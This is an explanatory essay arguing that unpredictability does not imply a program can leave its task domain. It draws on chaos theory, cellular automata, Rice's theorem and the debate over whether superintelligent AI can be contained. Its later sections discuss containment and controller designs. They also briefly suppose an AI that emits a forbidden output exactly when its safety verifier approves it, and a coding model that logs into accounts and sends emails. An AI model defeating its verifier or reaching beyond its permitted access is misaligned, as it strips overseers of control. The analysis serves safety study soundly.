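# Does unpredictable behaviour mean a program could leave its task domain?

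## What it means for a program to be unpredictable and to leave its domain

Computer programs often surprise their users, and sometimes the people who wrote them. Many people infer that if nobody can tell what a program will do next, it might do something outside the job its designers built it for. This inference is about as old as the first programs that played games well, and games are still the clearest cases for testing it.

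The builders of a strong chess program, such as IBM's Deep Blue, usually cannot predict its next move. This does not by itself show that the program could do something other than play chess, such as send an email or shut down the machine it runs on. That conclusion needs a further premise, because it goes from what an observer knows to what the program can do at all. Identifying the premise requires exact definitions of unpredictability and of leaving a domain.

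### Behaviour sets and task domains

A system's behaviour set, B, is everything the system can do across all possible inputs, random draws and reachable internal states. For a chess program, B includes its replies in positions that no game has yet produced. The task domain, D, is the set of outputs and effects that the designers intended. For the chess program, these are legal moves and their ordinary results, such as a piece moving on the screen or the game ending in a win or a draw. A system is confined when all of B lies inside D (B ⊆ D), so a single behaviour outside D breaks confinement, however rarely it occurs.

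Computer scientists who verify programs use a condition of the same form. They call the record of one execution a trace and treat a requirement as a set of acceptable traces. *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (2025) gives the standard definition, which is that a system satisfies such a requirement if and only if all its traces belong to the set. This definition does not refer to an observer. B depends on the program and the machine that runs it, D depends on what the designers intended, and whether B lies inside D does not depend on how much anyone knows.

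### Unpredictability as a spread of probabilities

Unpredictability does need an observer. A system is unpredictable, relative to some observer, when that observer cannot tell which member of B will occur. The usual way to put a number on this is Shannon entropy. If the observer gives each behaviour b a probability p(b), the uncertainty in bits is

H = −Σ p(b) log₂ p(b).

The sum is zero when the observer is sure what will happen. With n possible behaviours, it reaches its maximum of log₂ n when they all seem equally likely. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

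The same program can be much more unpredictable to one observer than to another. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. Given one sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds, and Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. An observer who regards all 10¹⁶ strings of sixteen digits as equally likely replies faces about 53 bits of uncertainty. Someone with the program text and enough patience can work out the reply, so they face none. The behaviour set is the same for both observers and contains only sixteen-figure numbers, so the 53 bits of uncertainty give no reason to expect any other kind of reply.

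A fair die can be treated as an unpredictable system whose task domain is the whole numbers from one to six. Before each throw, an observer has log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of uncertainty, and no amount of study will reduce it. But the die never shows a seven, because none of its faces has seven spots.

A program with only two behaviours, one of them forbidden, leaves its observer with at most one bit of uncertainty. This is a special case of a rule that *Model Checking Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2019) uses for information leaks, where a limit of 2ᶜ distinguishable outputs corresponds to a limit of c bits. If the observer puts the chance of the forbidden behaviour at one in a thousand, the uncertainty falls to about 0.011 bits, and by this measure the program is more than two hundred times as predictable as the die. Yet the program, unlike the die, can leave its domain. Even a program that always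 performs the forbidden behaviour, and so leaves the observer with no uncertainty, is not confined to its domain.

So the two properties vary independently, and a long game can be very unpredictable without the program leaving its domain. In a position with thirty legal moves, an observer who thinks them all equally likely has about 4.9 bits of uncertainty. Over forty such choices the total is nearly 200 bits, all of it about which legal moves will be played.

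Program verification theory also puts the two properties in different classes. A single illegal move disproves confinement, but one execution can't show how uncertain an observer should have been, because that depends on what else could have happened. Verification researchers call a property that belongs to a whole set of traces, or executions, a hyperproperty. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) places entropy-based limits on information flow in this class. Information flow is how much a program's outputs reveal about its secret inputs, and for a deterministic program with no other inputs it equals an outsider's uncertainty about the output beforehand. The paper's proof relies on the fact that adding traces with the same output can lower the flow. By contrast, adding traces to a system that has already left its domain never restores confinement.

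The two get mixed up in practice because an observer may be unsure both which member of B will occur and what B contains, and these doubts feel much alike. Someone watching a die has only the first doubt, because they can count the faces, but someone watching a large program may have both. Only the doubt about what B contains bears on confinement, and learning to predict the program's ordinary behaviour may do little to remove it.

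### Forbidden outputs, outside effects and faults

"Leaving the domain" covers three different events, and a safeguard against one may be useless against the others.

In the simplest sense, a program leaves its domain when it produces an output that its designers ruled out. For example, a chess program might move a rook diagonally or return a line of prose instead of a move. Whether this can happen depends on what the code can output and what the channel to the outside world will accept.

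An outside effect is a consequence that permitted outputs have beyond the task domain. For example, a chess program on a subscription website might play only legal moves and win every game, until the human members get tired of losing and cancel. Nobody planned to lose the subscribers. An observer could predict every move correctly and still not foresee the cancellations, because they depend on what the moves lead to outside the game.

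A program's specification describes what it is supposed to do, and its implementation is the code and hardware that run. A fault makes the implementation depart from the specification. Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave otherwise than its designers intended, from "errors of conclusion", in which a machine in perfect working order prints something false. He added that philosophers like to discuss abstract machines, which are by definition incapable of errors of functioning, and that such machines are mathematical fictions. This matters for any argument about confinement, because even if someone proves that the behaviour set of the specified chess program lies inside D, the physical computer may have a larger behaviour set. An error of conclusion need not take a program out of its domain, since a chess program that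 loses its queen through a bad but legal move is still playing chess.

### Implication and evidence

The die and the Manchester program are both unpredictable and confined, and either one is enough to show that unpredictability does not imply an ability to leave the domain. A surprise might still be evidence that a program is not confined. Whether it is, and how strong that evidence is, depends on a comparison that people seldom make explicitly.

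Let U be the hypothesis that the program is not confined, and let S be the event that it surprises its observer. Bayes' rule gives the probability of U after the surprise:

P(U | S) = P(S | U) P(U) / [P(S | U) P(U) + P(S | not U) P(not U)].

Suppose that the observer starts with a 1% probability that the program is unconfined. If confined and unconfined programs surprise people equally often, the two likelihoods cancel and the probability stays at 1%, however startling the move was. Suppose instead that an unconfined program produces a surprise with probability 0.6 and a confined one with probability 0.3. Then the probability that the program is unconfined rises to (0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.3), or about 2%.

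These figures are only illustrative, but the same reasoning applies to any figures. How much a surprise should change the observer's estimate depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, which can't be worked out from the frequency of surprises alone. The ratio can even be below one. If the surprises are mostly brilliant moves, and brilliant moves come mostly from carefully built programs with thoroughly tested rules, a surprise should make the observer slightly less worried. Swapping the two likelihoods, for example, lowers the 1% to about 0.5%.

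There is an argument for a ratio above one. A surprise shows that the observer's understanding of the program was wrong or incomplete somewhere, so it may have other gaps, including about what the program can output. This argument is strongest when the surprised person is the one who vouched for the program's limits. It is very weak when everybody expected that kind of surprise, as when a program built to outplay its author does so.

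Repeated surprises from one program are seldom independent, so they add less evidence than their number suggests. If they were independent, five surprises, each twice as likely from an unconfined program as from a confined one, would raise the probability that the program is unconfined from 1% to about 24%. But if a chess program searches further ahead than its opponent, that explains the fifth unexpected move as well as the first, so the later moves add almost no evidence.

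The content of the surprise matters much more. A confined chess program has zero probability of moving a rook diagonally, so one reliable observation of that move raises the probability of U from 1% to 100%. An unexpected legal move may surprise a spectator just as much, but it would not prove U.

### Turing, Wiener and Samuel

The three writers who first argued over surprising machines were mostly talking about different things. Turing was answering an objection he drew from Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer planned by Charles Babbage. Lovelace wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. One version of the objection holds that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. Turing replied, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," and explained that he did too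 little calculation to know what to expect, or did it hurriedly and carelessly.

Turing thought the objection rested on a mistake that philosophers and mathematicians tend to make, which is to assume that a mind which grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at the same moment. Nobody does, so a person can know every rule in a program and still not know what the rules will produce. A University of Birmingham article, *What got lost in translation*, calls it peculiar that Turing turned a point about originating into one about surprising. That criticism seems fair as an account of Lovelace, but the change is useful for the question of confinement because it led Turing to state clearly that much surprise arises when observers haven't worked out the consequences of what they know. His remark concerns none of the three ways of leaving a domain, and nothing in it suggests that the surprising machines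 did anything except what their wiring and programs laid down.

Ten years later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, drew a darker lesson in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. He argued that machines already outdo their designers in some respects, which can make them both effective and dangerous. His main example was a program that learned to play checkers (draughts) and could beat the man who had programmed it after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener wrote that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

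Arthur Samuel wrote that program at IBM, and its design limited what "escape" could mean on the board. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) explains that he first coded the rules of legal play. At each turn, the program computed every possible next move, looked several moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features such as the balance of pieces. Learning changed the scores and the weights but gave the program no new kinds of move to choose from.

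Brute calculation could not predict the moves of Samuel's checkers program. Samuel estimated that exploring the game completely would involve around 10⁴⁰ choices, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. After 8 or 10 hours of machine play, the program played better than Samuel, but all its unforeseen moves were legal moves in checkers. Its goal was also fixed. Samuel observed that reversing the sign on the piece-balance term would make the program play "give-away" checkers, and that learning would then just make it better at giving its pieces away.

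Wiener's other, stronger examples are all outside effects. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsalable stock before he found out that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games with badly chosen rules for victory could win on points but sacrifice national survival. Wiener worried about "undesired consequences outside the frame of the strategy of the game", which closely fits the definition of an outside effect. Yet the factory is hardly unpredictable, since it makes bottles as expected. The trouble comes from an objective that ignores whether anyone is buying them.

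In Wiener's argument, unpredictability matters because it makes harm harder to stop. Machines act faster than people can follow, so an operator may not understand what is happening until the task is finished, and until then does not know when to intervene. This is a serious point about control, but it concerns how much damage a program does outside its domain and leaves open whether the program can have any effect there.

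Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes the central passage, in which he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* gives a version in which he contradicts Wiener by name. Samuel added that any intentions a machine seems to show are those of the programmer, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules. He made one exception, for "an infrequent case of malfunctioning". His claim is therefore that a working machine outputs only what its instructions and data determine.

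Read that way, the claim is correct, but it does not show that a program will stay within its domain. A programmer can include a forbidden behaviour without noticing because, as Turing pointed out, people can write down rules without realising what follows from them. The claim also does not rule out the bottle factory case, where the ruinous output follows from the owner's instruction under the owner's own rules.

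Samuel kept his position for two decades. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reported his view that the checkers program beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, not through any technique people could not know, and that no machine would do anything until somebody had shown it how. In draft comments on an earlier, calmer paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) called the later fears "largely unjustified" and complained of people who were "flaying the computer for man's failings". He also endorsed that paper's line that the danger of machines lay in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". A factory that buries its owner in bottles fits that description. The two men disagreed about how much to fear outside effects and who was to blame for them, but much less about whether they could happen.

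## Complex deterministic behaviour inside fixed limits

A deterministic program's rules and current state determine everything it does next. The program can still be very hard to predict. One well-understood reason is chaos, in which tiny differences between two starting states grow until the states no longer resemble each other. Some chaotic systems are so simple that school algebra is enough to prove where they can and cannot go, so they provide a clean test of whether complex behaviour lets a system leave its domain.

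### How small errors grow

Mathematicians often study chaos with a map, which is a rule that turns a number x into a new number f(x). Applying the rule repeatedly produces a sequence called an orbit. *From Deterministic Chaos to Anomalous Diffusion* (Klages, 2008) starts with a map that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole-number part, so that 0.3 goes to 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. The distance between two very close starting points doubles at each step, growing by a factor of 2ⁿ after n steps, until the points are too far apart for the doubling to continue.

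In general, a small error δ₀ grows or shrinks roughly as

δₙ ≈ δ₀ e^(λn).

The Lyapunov exponent λ is the long-run average of ln |f′(x)| along the orbit, where f′ is the slope of the map. Errors die away if λ is negative and grow exponentially if it is positive. This exponential growth is called sensitive dependence on initial conditions. The doubling map has a slope of 2 almost everywhere, so its exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69.

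In binary, doubling a number moves its digits one place to the left, and dropping the whole part deletes the leading digit. An observer who knows only the first 23 binary digits of the starting point therefore loses one digit per step, or one bit in the units of the previous section. After 23 steps, the observer has no idea where in the interval the number is.

Klages separates the map into two actions. Doubling stretches the interval, which pulls neighbouring points apart. Dropping the whole-number part cuts the stretched interval and lays the pieces on top of each other, which keeps the motion bounded. Stretching alone would also make errors grow exponentially, but every orbit that started above zero would go to infinity. The irregular behaviour comes from repeated stretching in a limited space. Klages first defines chaos for maps that take an interval into itself, so their orbits stay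 in the interval by definition. He then turns to open systems, whose orbits can escape.

### One equation, four cases

The logistic map includes both kinds:

x → r·x(1 − x).

The biologist Robert May popularised the logistic map in 1976 as a model of an animal population, where x is the population as a fraction of its maximum and r sets the growth rate. A population cannot be negative or exceed its maximum, so the natural task domain is the interval [0, 1]. Depending on r and the starting point, the model's behaviour can be predictable or unpredictable, and either kind can stay inside the interval or leave it.

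| Setting | First values | Predictable? | Stays in [0, 1]? |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 3.2, from 0.5 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.512, 0.7995, 0.5129 | Yes | Yes |
| r = 4, from 0.3 | 0.3, 0.84, 0.538, 0.994, 0.022, 0.088 | Only a few steps ahead | Yes |
| r = 4.1, from 0.3 | 0.3, 0.861, 0.491, 1.025, −0.104, −0.468 | In general, not when it will leave | No |
| r = 4, from 1.5 | 1.5, −3, −48, −9408 | Yes, it heads for minus infinity | No |

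At r = 3.2, almost every orbit that starts in the interval settles into a two-step cycle between about 0.513 and 0.799. Near the cycle, an error shrinks to 16% of its size every two steps. Someone with only a rough idea of the starting point can predict that the thousandth value will be one of these two numbers, and can usually predict which one.

At r = 4, every orbit of the map that starts in [0, 1] stays there, even though small errors in the starting point grow quickly. The slope of the map is 4 − 8x, so a single step can multiply a small error by nearly four near the ends of the interval or almost erase it near the middle. On average, the error doubles at each step. *Faster than expected escape for a class of fully chaotic maps* (2012) uses a change of variable that turns this map into the tent map, which stretches every small distance by exactly two. An error of one in ten million grows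 to about the size of the interval in 23 steps, because 2²³ is about 8.4 million. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely delays this by only about ten steps.

A small increase in r changes that. The map is highest at x = ½, where its value is r/4, and at r = 4.1 this is 1.025. The value exceeds 1 whenever x falls in a gap around ½ of width

√(1 − 4/r) ≈ 0.156,

which runs from about 0.422 to 0.578. If someone picks starting points uniformly from [0, 1], about 16% of them leave at the first step. There is no way back, because a value above 1 makes the next value negative, and after that each value is more than 4.1 times as far from zero as the one before.

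Orbits that miss the gap at first can fall into it later, as the one in the table does at its third value. *On the dynamics of skew tent maps* (2017) proves for a related family of maps, by the method used for the logistic map above r = 4, that every point escapes to minus infinity except those in a Cantor set, an infinite set of scattered points with a total length of zero. Motion on the Cantor set is chaotic, so orbits stay chaotic for ever only if they never escape, and the behaviour of the others eventually becomes very simple.

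An observer can thus be almost certain that an orbit will leave but have little idea when. *Hamiltonian dynamics, nanosystems, and nonequilibrium statistical mechanics* shows that the escape time from a similar open map varies with the starting point in an extremely complex way.

The last case uses the same rule as the confined one, with r = 4, but starts from 1.5. The orbit runs off predictably towards minus infinity. Whether the r = 4 map is confined therefore depends on its permitted starting points as well as its rule.

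Watching orbits is a poor way to tell a confined map from an unconfined one. At r = 4.000001, the gap is only 0.0005 wide. An orbit of the r = 4 map has a density of 2/π near ½, by the formula in *Faster than expected escape for a class of fully chaotic maps*, so the chance of escape is about one in 3,100 at each step. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) derives the general rule that the average time before escape grows in proportion to 1/√(r − 4). A tester who watched a few hundred steps would usually see no difference between this map and the one at r = 4, and would find them equally hard to predict.

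### A proof without orbits

Algebra separates the two maps at once. Take r = 4 and any x in [0, 1]. Both x and 1 − x are at least zero, so f(x) = 4x(1 − x) is at least zero. Also,

1 − f(x) = 1 − 4x + 4x² = (1 − 2x)².

A square is never negative, so f(x) is at most one. Every point in the interval therefore maps to a point in the interval, so a sequence that starts there never leaves.

This proof covers infinitely many orbits without computing any of them. It works because [0, 1] is an invariant set, meaning that the system never leaves it once inside. To prove that a system stays inside its task domain, it is enough to find a set that contains every permitted starting state, lies inside the task domain and maps into itself. Errors can grow inside the set without affecting the proof, because the proof does not depend on where in the set the system is.

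Sometimes the same approach gives tighter limits. *Some Combinatorial Aspects of Discrete Non-linear Population Dynamics* (2016) points out that for r between 2 and 4, unless the orbit starts at exactly 0 or 1, it soon enters the interval from f(r/4) to r/4 and stays there. At r = 3.9 this interval runs from about 0.095 to 0.975. An ecologist who trusted the model could not forecast the population in a distant year but could be sure it would be at least 9.5% of its maximum.

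For systems with many variables, engineers often describe the invariant set indirectly, with a barrier function. This is a function V of the system's state that is zero or negative at every permitted starting state and positive at every forbidden one. If the system's rules can never take V from zero or below to above zero, the system can never reach a forbidden state. For the logistic map, V(x) = x(x − 1) works, because it is positive exactly when x is outside [0, 1]. Putting f(x) in place of x gives

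V(f(x)) = r(1 − f(x)) · V(x).

At r = 4 the multiplier is 4(1 − 2x)², which is never negative, so V cannot change from negative to positive. At r = 4.1 the multiplier is negative exactly when x lies in the gap, which is where orbits get out, so the proof fails there.

For a system that moves continuously, it is enough that V never increases. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hung from the end of another, can swing chaotically, but its motion adds no energy and friction only removes it. If the pendulum starts from rest, V can be its current energy minus its starting energy. This proves that its centre of mass will never rise above its starting height, and the proof doesn't require predicting the swings.

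The hard part is finding V. Engineers often have a computer search through a family of candidates, such as polynomials, and the search can fail even when the system is confined. A failed search is therefore evidence of a way out only if there is reason to think the search would have found a barrier had one existed. The proof must also cover every disturbance the system will meet. For example, pushing the double pendulum adds energy that the original calculation left out.

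### A ball that gets out

In pinball, chaos and escape occur together. Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, considers a ball bouncing without friction among three round discs at the corners of a triangle. Each disc has a radius of R = 2 cm, and the space between any two is L = 5 cm. The player wants to keep the ball among the discs for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance d as it reaches a disc. Because the disc is curved, the ball meets it at a slightly different angle, and the bounce doubles this difference to at least 2d/R. Over the 5 cm or more to the next disc, this becomes a sideways error of at least (2L/R)d, or 5d, so the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, reaches 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. By then a ball that should hit the centre of a disc might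 miss it altogether. Heninger concludes that no intelligence, however great, could predict the ball's path among the discs for more than 12 bounces.

The ball leaves the space among the discs because there are gaps between them. If walls closed those gaps, the ball would still bounce unpredictably but would never get out. Even on the ordinary table, its unpredictable motion stays inside the cabinet, which has sides and a glass top.

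Chaos does matter in practice here, because it removes one way of keeping the ball in play. With perfect aim, a player could send the ball back and forth between two discs indefinitely. Real players cannot do this because each bounce magnifies their error. If a system stays in its domain only because someone keeps steering it, unpredictability can let it leave. Heninger notes that professional players therefore avoid the chaotic parts of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it up a ramp that returns it to them.

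Steering an unpredictable system may also work if it is frequent enough. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives the example of weather, which nobody can forecast in detail more than about ten days ahead. People can still partly control it, for instance by seeding clouds, if they adjust what they do every day, because each adjustment needs only a short forecast. A fixed limit needs no forecast, which is a reason to prefer one where someone can build it.

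### Behaviour with no shortcut

Chaos defeats observers who don't know the starting state exactly. For an observer who does, the logistic map at r = 4 even has a shortcut, because the formula xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀) jumps straight to the nth value. The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, describes an obstacle that remains even when the observer knows everything. He calls a system computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is, in effect, to go through all the same steps. (Cristopher Moore's 1990 work on undecidable dynamics describes an even stronger limit, on what any algorithm can say about the long run.)

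Wolfram's favourite examples are cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule. In one of them, rule 110, each cell holds a 0 or a 1. The entire program is that a cell becomes 0 if it and its two neighbours read 000, 100 or 111, and becomes 1 otherwise. Yet with a suitable first row, it can carry out any computation that a computer can. Israeli and Goldenfeld's *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* calls it the only one of the 256 simplest automata that anyone has proved to be irreducible.

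Even so, Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that rule 110 never generates the pattern 01010, which can appear only if someone puts it in the first row. To prove this, suppose that the pattern did arise. The three cells in the row above that produced its middle 0 must have been 000, 100 or 111.

- If they read 000 or 100, the last two are 00. The next cell of the pattern is a 1, and since 000 gives 0, the cell after 00 must be a 1. The last cell of the pattern then comes from 010 or 011. Both give 1, but the pattern needs a 0.
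- If they read 111, the same thing goes wrong on the left. The cell before 11 must be a 0, since 111 gives 0 and the pattern needs a 1. The first cell of the pattern then comes from 001 or 101, and both give 1 where the pattern needs a 0.

So no row can produce 01010. If we read five neighbouring cells as a binary number from 0 to 31, the number ten never appears after the first row, whatever the automaton is computing. We may have to work through a million rows to learn what the millionth contains, but we know in advance that it doesn't contain a ten.

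### Wolfram's claim about constraints

Wolfram argues that if the behaviour of an AI or its surroundings is irreducible, rules meant to stop the AI from doing anything bad can never guarantee what will happen. He thinks nobody could prove that the AI will never do anything crazy, on any realistic definition of "crazy". In his view, the only systematic way to avoid surprises is to make the system reducible, which means giving up the full power of computation. He told the podcaster Joe Walker that with any system of constraints on AIs, "There will always be an unexpected consequence."

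Wolfram also accepts that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", or features that people can predict, such as the leftmost cell of some automaton always being black. The missing 01010 in rule 110 is another such feature. Since rule 110 can perform any computation, a designer does not have to give up computational power to get a guarantee. The disagreement is then about which guarantees are possible. Wolfram asserts that the ones people want from an AI are not, but he does not show this case by case.

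Israeli and Goldenfeld tested how common such pockets are. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a simplified value and looked for a new automaton that would predict the simplified values exactly. Running the new automaton on the simplified starting values had to give the same result as running the original and then simplifying its output. They succeeded with 240 of the 256 simplest automata.

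Rule 146, for example, produces fine detail that looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into blocks of three and recorded only whether each block was solid, meaning that all three cells were 1. These records follow rule 128, under which a block stays solid only if both neighbouring blocks are also solid. A run of solid blocks therefore loses one block from each end at every step of rule 128, so a run of 30 disappears after 15 steps, or 45 steps of rule 146. An observer can know this without being able to predict the cells around the run.

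Their result has limits as a reply to Wolfram. The 16 automata they could not simplify include rule 30, one of the most random-looking, and they did not know whether the cause was a lack of computing power or something deeper. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. They also accepted any simplification that worked, whereas a safety engineer needs to predict a particular property chosen in advance. They limited their conclusions to systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules, so it is unclear how far those conclusions apply to a large trained program.

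In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld concede that the case of rule 110 could seem trivial, since any automaton that loses information about its past will have patterns it cannot reach. They therefore add a 14-state automaton that, like rule 110, can carry out any computation. If they choose the unused parts of its rule suitably, it has a simplified version in which every cell keeps its value, and this version tracks three kinds of lasting structure in the original.

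A physicist may well find a missing pattern uninteresting, but a fact does not have to be interesting to show that a program is confined. A die's lack of a seventh face is also trivial, yet it rules out rolling a seven.

### Which surprises follow from irreducibility

Irreducibility supports the claim that people will often fail to foresee which permitted behaviour a system will produce. It also gives reason to worry about effects outside the program, such as the chess website losing subscribers. Wolfram's argument applies to an AI's surroundings as well as to the AI itself, so there may be no shortcut for predicting markets or crowds even if there is one for predicting the program.

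Irreducibility does not support the claim that a system will produce an output its rules exclude. It also does not show that an unforeseen consequence will be harmful, or even outside the domain. Wolfram's "always" goes further than his argument, because having no general way to rule something out is not a reason to expect it. The orbits at r = 4 keep taking values that nobody foresaw, but all of those values lie between 0 and 1.

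The practical difficulty with a fixed limit is often that it also blocks useful behaviour. Wolfram gave Walker the example of letting a language model write code and run it on his own computer, where it might log in to his accounts and send emails. He considered forbidding it to modify any file, but he objected that this would also stop the program from doing much that he would find useful. An operating system can check each attempt to write to a file without predicting what the code will do next, and Wolfram did not say that irreducibility would make the rule impossible to enforce.

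## What undecidability results say about a particular program

An observer can run a system that is irreducible in Wolfram's sense and watch what it does. But watching can't show that a program will never do something forbidden, because it might do so one step after the observer stops. Some questions about everything a program will ever do are undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers them correctly in every case. Confinement also concerns everything a program can do, so undecidability seems to threaten any guarantee of it, and several writers have concluded that nobody can contain a sufficiently powerful AI.

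### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program and input.

Suppose a checker could tell whether any program halts on any given input. A programmer could then write a program Q that reads the text of any program P, uses the checker to find out whether P halts when given its own text, and does the opposite. Q runs for ever if the checker's answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "runs for ever". If Q is given its own text, the checker's answer about Q is wrong either way. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the same argument to safety checks in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They describe a hypothetical AI that runs a verifier on its own code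 and produces a forbidden output exactly when the verifier approves the code.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute, meaning any question whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Whether a program ever produces a forbidden output is one of these questions, so no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it is confined.

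Rice's theorem limits methods that must work for every program. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, stresses that it does not stop anyone from establishing a fact about a particular program. For a single program and input, a correct algorithm always exists, since either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer, but it is hard to know which one does.

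Rice's theorem also allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". Such a checker might approve only programs with no instruction that can produce the forbidden output, and answer "don't know" for the rest. It would never approve an unconfined program, though it would answer "don't know" for many confined ones.

### Running a program and then doing harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) present the best-known application of these ideas to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They consider a function Harm(R, D) that would always correctly determine whether running program R on input D will harm humans. A second function, Control(R, D), would block the run if Harm returns yes and allow it otherwise. Their proof that Harm cannot exist has four steps.

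1. Suppose that Harm exists and is always right.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, with two lines. The first runs T on I, and the second calls HarmHumans(), an operation that harms people and takes a finite time.
3. If T halts on I, HaltHarm goes on to its second line and harms people. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never gets there.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T halts on I. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm does not exist.

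The proof is valid, but it assumes the ability to do harm. The language already includes HarmHumans(), and somebody has written a call to it into the program. T's unpredictability does not create HarmHumans().

The third step also depends on T being harmless. Otherwise T might hurt someone while running for ever, and harm would no longer coincide with halting. Alfonseca and colleagues justify this by saying that "a Turing machine is isolated from the external world". (A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, with a finite table of rules and an endless tape on which it reads and writes symbols.) T can be any program, including one whose halting nobody will ever settle, and they are still certain that it harms no one, because it has no channel through which to do so. Their proof relies on a program that is both unpredictable and confined. Without its second line, HaltHarm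 would be just as hard to predict but could not hurt anybody.

Their definition of containment also requires control to stop every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A controller that only had to stop harmful runs would be easy to write, since it could refuse to run anything. A more useful one could run T and block any call to HarmHumans(), without determining whether T halts. That works only if harm has to pass through an operation that the controller can recognise, which is easy to arrange in a two-line program and much harder in a system that talks to people.

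### From any program to one machine

The theorem so far concerns arbitrary programs. To apply it to a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, and that its language contains HarmHumans(). They argue that people will want such machines for the hardest problems, including epidemics, poverty and climate change. These machines would use general-purpose programming languages and powerful sensors, and would take the state of the world as their input. Formal verification, or proving mathematically that a program has some property, works only for restricted classes of programs and inputs. Alfonseca and colleagues mention train scheduling as an application and think that the restrictions make the method useless for superintelligence.

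The proof does not apply to every machine that can run any program. For example, a universal machine could run whatever program T it receives, report the result and never call HarmHumans(), even though nobody could say in general when it would finish. For the proof to work on one fixed machine, that machine must respond to some inputs by running T and then doing harm. Anyone could then show that the machine is unconfined by giving it a T that stops at once.

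If a particular program did no harm on any input, an algorithm that always answered "no harm" would be right every time, and the question of which inputs make the program do harm would be decidable. So if that question is undecidable, some inputs do make the program do harm. Unpredictability can therefore show that a program could leave its task domain, but only if there is a proof of undecidability about the forbidden act itself. Undecidability about anything else, such as which inputs make the program halt, does not imply that it can do harm.

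Later writers often drop these conditions. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, cites the theorem as a reason perfect containment is impossible. Haider defines complete control as the ability both to predict an AI's actions fully and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in every scenario. By that definition, a chess program is not under complete control if nobody can foresee its next move. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* infers from the work of Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. Even if that is right, it does not establish what such a model can do.

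The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk objected within weeks of the theorem's publication. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable, whatever is true of programs in general. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers also reason about the particular programs they write, and have proved that an operating system was correctly implemented.

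CSER also rejects the assumption of universality, arguing that designers could build even a very capable AI so that it does not run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing which problems to work on, so their choices are not arbitrary. This is a fair reply to a claim of impossibility, but it is weaker as a forecast of what people will build, because the most autonomous class of AI agents that Melo and colleagues describe writes and executes its own code. Safety for those agents has to come from limiting what that code can reach.

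The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that many individual programs are predictable and that approximate methods could reduce the error rate to any level above zero. They add that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. CSER agrees that complex programs may have unintended consequences that nobody foresees in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

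### Questions that Rice's theorem does not cover

Alfonseca and colleagues describe Rice's theorem as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine. Fox shows that this is too broad, using the property of having exactly twelve states (a state is one of the internal conditions listed in the rule table). The property is non-trivial because some machines have it and others do not, but anyone can check it by counting the states.

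Rice's theorem covers only what Fox calls semantic traits. If one machine has such a trait, so does every other machine that computes the same function. Running time is not a semantic trait, because adding pointless loops to a program makes it slower without changing its answers. A requirement to finish within a time limit therefore falls outside the theorem, and some such requirements are easy to check. A machine can read at most 1,000 squares of its tape in 1,000 steps, so a finite number of trials will show whether it always stops within that limit. The same trials will show whether it ever prints something forbidden within those steps.

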